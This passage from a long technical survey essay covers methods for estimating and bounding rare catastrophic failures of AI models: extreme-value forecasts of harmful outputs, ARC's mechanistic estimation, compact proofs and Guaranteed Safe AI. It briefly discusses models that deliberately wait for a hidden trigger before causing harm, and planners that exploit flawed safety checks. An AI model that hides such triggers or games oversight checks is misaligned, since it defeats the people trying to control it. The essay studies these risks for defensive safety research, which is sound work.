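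*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces this with a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They are all proper scoring rules, which means nobody can improve their expected score by reporting anything but their best estimate. In the symmetric setting, a tenfold error in either direction has a loss of about 3.

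Which method does best depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. When Wu and Hilton penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting inside the network beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activity on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, recombined activity did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate.

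The paper suggests that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates. This is a reasonable way to choose between methods, but a tendency to overestimate does not provide an upper bound, because a method that overestimates for most tokens can still give a far too low estimate for the token that matters.

### Extrapolating from the worst test inputs

Jones and colleagues don't search for failures at all. They measure r(x) for a small set of test requests and use the largest values to forecast what will happen with many more. Let Q(n) be the value of r(x) that one request in n exceeds. They find that, for large n,

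−ln Q(n) ≈ A × n^(−k)

where A and k are constants that they fit to the ten largest values in the test set. This is a straight line on a graph of −ln(−ln r) against ln n.

The following invented figures show how it works. Each time n grows by a factor of ten, the exponent of ten in Q(n) halves.

| One request in | has an r(x) above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
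| 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1 million | 32% | forecast |

A developer who ran each of 1,000 test requests once would probably see no failure, but one request in 100,000 is forecast to fail at least 10% of the times it is run.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. No theorem shows that a language model's r(x) has a tail that leads to the Gumbel shape, or that 1,000 requests reach far enough into the tail for the line to apply. Jones and colleagues rely on experiments for both assumptions.

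The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with up to 100,000 requests for each written by another model. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest r(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually counted only one exact sentence as a failure, because a single run of the model gives that sentence's probability.

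The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts' average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test requests to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction because it understates the risk.

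The method did better in a more realistic test that counted any answer containing a key ingredient. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were much larger. When no test request had an r(x) above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely different standing instructions were to make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. For individual questions, the average error was 0.05 on the probability scale.

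None of these forecasts went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to work for billions of requests, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 test requests to the 12 billion weekly messages in the earlier invented example would extend the line by seven orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test set, which fails when attackers adapt to the model.

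Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the worst new requests from their own estimates of r(x). However, they used 7,725 reworded requests, with 25 rewordings of each original, and divided them at random into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every request in the deployment set therefore had another version in the test set. The experiment shows that the predictions carry over to new wordings, but not whether they carry over to new kinds of request.

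### When the tail contains something new

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts into several parts. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, and a curved tail can push it either way. A rare kind of input that is missing from the test set makes the forecast too low, because a line through the highest test scores doesn't account for it. On real user prompts marked as toxic, with an offensive first word from the model counted as a failure, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

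One approach changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It repeatedly splits a large set of training inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, uses the small set to forecast the highest risk scores in the large one, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the forecast error. Training could reduce this error by making the model riskier, so the method blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

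In a game where a language model must not reveal a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. In a simulated grid with rare traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. The gain was smaller on the toxic prompts, where the experiment used a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, the squared error fell by a median factor of 3.3 over 40 sets of new prompts.

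This training can correct for kinds of failure that are too rare to appear in the small test set but do appear in the large one. A kind missing from both adds nothing to the forecast error, however dangerous it is. The training might still happen to affect it, but the measured error wouldn't show whether it had.

### Guarding against missed failures

All of these estimates depend on the search or test set having reached every important kind of failure. A developer using importance sampling can guard against kinds of failure the search missed by drawing half the samples from D itself. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single unexpected failure cannot make the estimate thousands of times too high.

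This precaution gives little protection against missed kinds of failure. In the earlier example, 500 draws from D have only a 0.5% chance of including the second kind of failure, so the estimate will still usually be about eleven times too low. If n samples reveal no new kind of failure, applying the rule of three to the half drawn from D gives a 95% upper bound of about 6/n on the combined probability of all the missed kinds. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes about six billion samples, however well the proposal finds failures the developer already knows about.

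Wu and Hilton describe a case where no search would help. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a particular string, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that string as zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ instead. Wu and Hilton take this as a reason to look for mechanistic estimates, which a program would calculate from the network's weights without needing an example of the failure.

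## Computing tail probabilities from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's approach to mechanistic estimates is to follow the whole input distribution D through the network's weights and calculate how much of its probability ends in failure. This approach most directly challenges the claim that deep learning adds no tools for bounding risk, because it could detect failures that no sample contains.

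Hilton imagines a model in which three neurons each detect one detail of a news article, such as the president's name, and which misbehaves only when all three are active. A developer may not know what text would activate any of them, but could see from the weights that the three together cause the failure. D then only has to give some small probability to text that activates all three. The developer could, for example, fill in the president's name and other details of ordinary articles at random.

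### The presumption of independence

The simplest estimate for the three neurons is the product of the shares of inputs on which each one is active, which is correct if the neurons are independent. The presumption of independence is the working rule of treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked in 2022 whether a general theory of estimation could be based on it.

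The Alignment Research Center illustrates the rule with a logic puzzle about five letters, each true or false:

(a or not c or d) and (not b or c or not e) and (b or not d or e)

If someone sets the letters at random, each bracket is true with probability 7/8, so the presumption gives (7/8)³, or about 67%. In fact 20 of the 32 possible settings work, which is 62.5%. The estimate is a little too high because no setting makes two brackets false at once. For example, the first is false only if c is true, and the second only if c is false. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate. If the "nots" had been placed at random, the average over all such puzzles would be exactly (7/8)³.

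Estimating the factors of a rare event's probability separately can take far fewer samples than estimating the probability directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, far too low to estimate by direct sampling. The Center estimates that about three million samples are enough to estimate the three factors, which is optimistic, because a million samples for each condition give only a 25% chance of seeing all three at least once. If any condition is never seen, the estimated product is zero. A hundred million samples for each would give every factor to within about 10%, and the total would still be a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁸ samples needed, on average, to see the catastrophe once.

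Everything depends on the independence. In another of the Center's examples, the catastrophe detector C flags an action when 20 features of the model's internal activity are all active, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. Multiplying gives

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

But if the 20 features always fire together, the probability is 10⁻². The same 20 measurements fit both answers, which differ by 38 orders of magnitude.

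Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose that one input in a million activates all 20 features through a common cause, and that the features are otherwise independent. The failure probability is then about 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times the estimate that assumes independence. But any two features are active together on about 1.01 inputs in 10,000, compared with 1.00 if they were independent. Detecting this difference in a given pair would take hundreds of millions of samples, while plain testing would probably find a failure within a few million. A method that presumes independence therefore also needs to use the weights to find common causes. If one earlier unit feeds all 20 features, a program that reads the weights can find that unit and treat the features as independent only after fixing its value.

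### Following a distribution through the layers

One way to automate this is to model the activity of each layer in turn. A program starts with a description of D, works out what the first layer does to it, uses the result to describe the second layer's input, and continues to the output. If C is also a network, the program treats it as extra layers at the end.

In the simplest version, each description is a Gaussian, specified by a mean for every unit and a covariance for every pair of units. A ReLU turns a Gaussian into a distribution that isn't Gaussian, so after each layer the program replaces that distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances.

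A small network shows how much this loses. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the network computes

z1 = x1
z2 = 0.6 × x1 + 0.8 × x2
h1 = ReLU(z1)
h2 = ReLU(z2)
y = ReLU(h1 − h2)

z1 and z2 are standard normal with a covariance of 0.6, so h1 and h2 each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and their covariance is 0.18. The difference h1 − h2 therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.32. If the difference were Gaussian, the mean of y would be 0.40 × √0.32, or about 0.23.

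The true average is 0.18. In 35% of cases, z1 and z2 are both negative and h1 − h2 is exactly 0, which a Gaussian can't represent. The approximation is poor here because only two units feed y. A weighted sum of 256 units with random weights is usually much closer to a Gaussian, so the method suits wide networks.

### Cumulants

Cumulant propagation improves on the Gaussian version by also tracking how each layer's distribution differs from a Gaussian. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced it in 2022. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that beats sampling on some networks. (Gabriel Wu, a different researcher, was Hilton's co-author on the rare-token experiments.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

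Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third order upwards are zero. The formal definition splits the average of a product into one term for each way of grouping its factors. For two factors, it is

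average of X × Y = κ(X) × κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X) is the mean of X and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three factors give five terms.

Cumulants pass through a matrix of weights exactly. If each unit's input z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values h, then

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = the sum over all a and b of Wᵢₐ × Wⱼᵦ × κ(hₐ, hᵦ), with β standing for b

Third-order cumulants need three weights in each term, fourth-order ones four, and so on.

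The ReLU is the step that requires approximation. Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, and keep only the first few terms. For two standard normal inputs with covariance ρ, this gives

covariance of the two ReLUs = 0.25 × ρ + 0.080 × ρ² + 0.007 × ρ⁴ + …

In the small network, ρ is 0.6 and the first two terms give 0.179, while the true value is 0.180. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. At a width of 256, the covariance is about 0.06 and the first term is accurate to about 2%.

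The shortcut fails when a unit is paired with itself, where ρ is 1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of 0.34, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated units separately, by also expanding powers of the ReLU. When the highest order they track is odd, they also add one number that summarises the next order. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

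The program needs a limit K on the order of the cumulants it tracks, because the number of entries grows quickly with the order. A network of width n = 256 has about 17 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. A factorized version of the algorithm compresses the highest-order entries and gives the same answer with about n times less computation when K is at least 3.

### Two theorems and their conditions

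Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to estimate a network's average output with a typical error of ε. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total grows like n²/ε².

By Wu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, the basic version of cumulant propagation achieves the same accuracy with the same order of computation. By Theorem 5.2, the factorized version needs only on the order of n/ε² computation, a factor of n less, if ε² is at most order 1/n².

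Both theorems assume independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n, Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. The last assumption excludes the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend the proofs to it. The theorems describe what happens as the width grows, and they omit constants that depend on the depth.

The theorems are also limited in two other ways as evidence about tail risk. First, they bound an average error over random networks. If the mean squared error is ε², up to 1% of networks could still have an error above 10ε on a given output. Second, they bound the absolute error. If the true probability of a failure is one in a billion and ε is one in ten thousand, an estimate of zero easily meets the bound, so the case for using the method on rare events comes from experiments.

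### Results on random networks

The experiments used ReLU networks with random weights, widths from 4 to 256, and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran the networks on about 17 billion inputs to get the true averages.

With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the gain was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement to sampling that spaces the samples evenly instead of drawing them at random, gained only a factor of 1 to 10.

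These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms often lose to sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) puts down to a lack of serious effort to optimise them for hardware. That problem looks fixable. Depth may not be. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

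(L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers. Tracking more cumulants helps a great deal when the network is much wider than it is deep, and very little otherwise.

### Rare events

In the test closest to tail risk, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that returns 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. The networks again had four hidden layers and a width of 256. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to the third order and used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

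Estimating a probability from N samples is less accurate than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N. At a probability 100 times lower than 1/N, about one in 570,000, the typical sampling error is ten times the probability itself. Cumulant propagation kept the error under 30% of the probability. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to match that, or 1,100 times the computation.

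The method outperformed sampling and three other baselines down to a probability of about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. A one-in-a-billion event is about 18 times rarer than that. The comparison used 205 random networks, grouped by the size of the true probability.

This is evidence that the weights can be used to estimate the size of a tail that the same amount of sampling would miss. But this tail is an easy one, because an output of a wide random network exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to add up, and the network hasn't been trained to respond differently to a particular phrase. In Wu and Hilton's trained transformers, which could have learned such a response, the best estimates from internal activity were less accurate than importance sampling.

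### Training on a calculated loss

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it to train the network. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. A failure with a probability of one in a billion and a loss of a billion adds 1 to the true average loss, but almost certainly adds nothing to the average over a million training examples. An accurate estimate computed from the weights would include that 1, and training would reduce it even if no one had ever seen the failure.

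The only demonstration so far is a small one called mechanistic distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match a "teacher" by following the gradient of the calculated difference between their outputs. The teacher had random weights and a width of 16, the student had a width of 8, and both had four hidden layers. With a similar amount of computation per step, the student learned well but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. Wu and colleagues suspect that the estimates get worse as training makes the student less random. If so, they would also get worse when training any useful network. The demonstration involved no rare failure, so the main promised advantage is still untested.

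### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's broader conjecture is that calculation can always do at least as well as sampling. A rough version of this matching sampling principle goes as follows. For every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than a constant times the list of weights. Given the explanation, the estimator takes no more than the order of time needed for N runs of the network, and satisfies

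squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

This is the error that N samples would give on average. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center does not define formally. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose an estimator runs a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time, but the explanation gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input and otherwise predicts an average of 0. The estimate should then be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1.

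The version stated above allows an explanation that just contains the answer. The full version therefore gives the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requires accurate answers on average over contexts. Another version adds that a second program, running alongside training, can build the explanation in about the same time as training takes. Developers would need this version because they can't use an explanation that nobody can find. The Center would accept doubling the cost of training to avoid catastrophe.

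The conjecture is bold because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it would let someone estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play a game.

Yet matching sampling isn't enough for rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the principle allows a squared error of about p/N. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is within that limit whenever p is below 1/N. With a million runs, an estimate of zero would therefore be acceptable for a one-in-a-billion failure. The Center hopes that a method that matches sampling even on the least structured networks will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

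### From random weights to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the results on random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training updates the weights.

In 2025, the Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. The Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the algorithm drops high-order cumulants, and training can make one of them larger than the low-order ones. The proposed method instead approximates the network by a polynomial, stores the coefficients in the explanation, and then has to sum an infinite series of terms built from them. Brute force can compute this sum if the hidden layer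 is enormous compared with the input, but the Center was still looking for an efficient way to do so for layers that are merely large.

The problem isn't solved for random networks either. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites outsiders to improve on them. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs. They may use any method, including sampling, but the Center strongly expects the best methods to avoid sampling entirely.

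The warm-up round used eight-layer networks of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the first full round would start on June 18, 2026, and use 32 layers, with prizes totaling more than $150,000 across both main rounds. Wu and colleagues conjecture a formula in which quadrupling the depth multiplies the limit on the squared error by 4^K, or 64 when the program tracks third-order cumulants. The computing budget for each network is 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

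According to AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, lower scores are better, and

score = squared error × the share of the budget used, but with a share of at least 0.1

Plain sampling with a tenth of the budget has ten times the squared error and a tenth of the multiplier, so its score stays the same. To win, a contestant has to get more accuracy out of each operation than plain sampling does, which makes the score a fair test of the Alignment Research Center's expectation. The separate prizes for the best algorithmic idea are a weaker test, because the Center awards them at its own discretion and, under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, favours mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling.

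### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano returned to run the Center in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot answer.

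His estimate rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. In essentially every case where a simulation has shown a surprising pattern, such as billiard balls that keep gathering on one side of the table, somebody has eventually worked out why. Christiano thinks this very likely holds for neural networks too, although they are far more complicated. At present, nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve a certain type of maths problem by analysing the model, although anyone can measure the rate.

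The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent finds much more complex behaviour, so perhaps it can find the explanations as well. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

He argues that a 10% chance is still worth pursuing. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers the Center's approach the most promising single backup. He expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

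In the discussion under his post, someone replying on the Center's behalf says that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models, would be a huge milestone. A commenter claims to have calculated the exact accuracy of one AlgZoo model from its 432 weights, but the code is private, so others can't readily check this.

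### How an estimate can be badly wrong

The Alignment Research Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed and gives a simple example. Let h be a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 and looks random. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the two values match.

They always match. But a program that can't see how h(x) depends on x treats the two values as separate coin flips, and puts the probability of a match at 50%. With 30 such comparisons, and a failure only if all 30 match, the program would estimate

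0.5³⁰ ≈ 1 in a billion

for a network that fails on every input. Ordinary testing would expose the mistake on the first try. It wouldn't if the network did this only after some rare trigger.

Modelling all the layers together would let a program detect when the same h(x) appears twice, but it creates a different problem. Suppose a function has an even chance of being 0 everywhere or of being 1 on exactly one of its N inputs, and it is infeasible to tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), although the true average is either 0 or 1/N. If the program's model of the activity includes only combinations that some real input produces, the program can't give this estimate without finding the input that gives 1. If the model also includes impossible combinations, a network that checks its own activity for consistency will seem to fail when it never does. The Center concludes that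 estimates should be computed from summary quantities, such as averages of products, that don't come from a complete distribution.

Accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, which rules out a method that is accurate on every network. The Center therefore aims only for estimates that reflect whatever information the model or its training process has about when failures occur. If a model deliberately waits for an opportunity to cause harm, some part of it must detect the opportunity, and a good explanation would include that part.

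This seems a reasonable standard for deliberate failures. It is harder to meet for accidental ones, because their probability may depend on facts that the network doesn't need to represent to do its task. Suppose a chatbot fails when a message is very rude, very long and written in verse. The weights might show that this combination is dangerous, but not necessarily how often people write such messages. However well the program analyzes the network, multiplying the frequencies of the three traits could give an answer that is wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction, because the traits may be correlated.

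The estimate can miss even deliberate failures if D leaves out the trigger, as with the imagined model that waits until 2032 to fail. The Center's own example is a model that fails only after somebody solves a cryptographic puzzle. If the solution is a particular 300-digit number and D generates 300 random digits, the correct estimate is 10⁻³⁰⁰, even if the solution will appear the next day.

The Center also doesn't require explanations to be checkable. An explanation may include the claim that training happened to pick unusually unlucky weights, which the estimator has to accept without verification. The estimates are meant to be accurate on average over the randomness in training, so they aren't certificates.

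### Proofs built from explanations

Explaining how a network works can also help prove bounds on its behavior. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute, to shorten proofs about the accuracy of small transformers. They called the results compact proofs. The transformers were trained to pick out the largest of a few numbers.

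With four numbers from 0 to 63, for example, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible for longer lists. A shorter proof starts from an explanation of how the network works, such as that its attention goes mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then only has to bound how much attention the smaller numbers can receive and how much that can change the output. It groups the inputs and assumes the worst case for each group, so it doesn't have to check them one by one. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but looser.

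Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of it gave tighter bounds. Later the same year, Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal and colleagues applied the approach to the ReLU layer of a small network that does modular addition (clock arithmetic). They treated the layer's sum over many units as an approximation to an integral.

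A lower bound on accuracy over random inputs is also an upper bound on tail risk, since an accuracy of at least 95% means a failure rate of at most 5%. Cumulant propagation does not give this kind of guarantee, but a 5% bound is still far above one in a billion. In the example with four numbers, a single wrong answer would give a failure rate of one in 16.8 million, so a bound of one in a billion would require a proof that the network is right on every input.

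The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is that small errors accumulate with no structure to explain them. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which shifts the output up or down by 0.001. If the directions are independent and random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof can't assume this, so it has to allow for all the effects pointing the same way, which gives a total of 10. The presumption of independence gives the smaller total by assuming the cancellation, which a proof would have to establish.

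## Whether the harm and the inputs can be specified

Every bound on tail risk depends on a catastrophe detector C, which defines what counts as a failure, and an input distribution D or a set of inputs, which defines what the bound covers. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, engineers can write both as a few inequalities, because a property such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when another aircraft is directly ahead" involves only the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

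"The answer never helps anyone cause mass harm" is a different kind of property, because any harm happens after the chatbot produces its text and depends on who reads it and what they do with it. The same explanation of how bacteria grow might help a nursing student or a terrorist. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) distinguishes between properties that relate inputs to outputs and properties that relate inputs to outcomes, which also require a model of the world.

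### The optimists' case

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool people have for controlling AI systems more intelligent than themselves. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, and one proof checker has only about 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI system could therefore write a program along with a proof that the program is safe, and people would only have to trust the specification and the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that won't operate without such a proof. For example, if terrorists used AI to design a virus and spread it with drones, neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would work.

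They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it that a powerful enough attacker may find. This inference holds for a computer if the axioms describe it completely. But when the property concerns the outside world, the lack of a proof may only mean that the axioms leave out a relevant fact. A proof also rules out violations only where the axioms hold.

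The argument therefore depends on how well people can describe the world and the harm. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that physical, digital and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". But they answer the objection that nobody can yet formalise "don't harm humans" by saying that easier properties are valuable too. One example is a guarantee that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, though this would still let in a thief with a stolen password.

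Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, develop the idea into a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. They divide the framework into three parts and rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety that version would provide.

| Part | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
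| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | People's intuitive judgements | A complete account of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A true upper bound on the failure probability, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on too many facts about the world to list. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem, because even unlimited data usually fits several accounts of what people want.

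Developers could use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, but an AI system that plans may exploit the proxy's mistakes. Suppose a planner chooses among a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and an automatic check wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A plan drawn at random from the approved ones is harmful about one time in a million. But if harmful plans score highest on the planner's goal, the planner picks a harmful plan whenever the check approves at least one, which happens about 63% of the time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

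### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and there are 1,000 steps, the risk could still be one in a thousand. Bounding the risk at one in a billion would require an ε of one in a trillion, and showing that by testing the model's predictions would take about three trillion independent checks without an error.

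Their other reply is that an AI system can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover the side effects of every plan the system might choose. A planner only needs to predict the results of its own plan well enough to succeed, and it can correct mistakes along the way.

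People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. The VerticalCAS test did this on a small scale by including a pilot who always makes the worst choice. A chatbot's users have far more choices than a pilot. If the set includes a user who would turn any useful chemistry into a weapon, the chatbot can't teach chemistry, but if that user is left out, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

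A learned world model might help where people can't write one by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment while building a simplified symbolic version of it for a verifier to analyse. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that even when predictions are accurate, errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions.

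### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

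The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI models because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

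The reported results are still modest. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The open-source tools are still in development. Under a funding call open until July 1, 2026, some teams would build and verify security-critical components and others would attack them. There is good reason to expect useful results in this area. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

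ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, so they aren't evidence that harm is impossible to specify. But the programme has moved towards properties that engineers know how to write down, and neither ARIA nor Ammann reports a specification of harm for a general-purpose chatbot. Ammann expects specifications to matter more as AI systems take over writing proofs. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people check specifications, for example by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

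### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification is very unlikely to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so removing every software fault would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

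*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier form of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. This seems right, but it doesn't address the transistor failure, which breaks no law of physics.

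Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. The effects of misinformation may be even harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance whose minds would have to be modeled.

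Even a perfect simulation needs accurate data about its starting point. A Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring such facts from data and allowing for the uncertainty.

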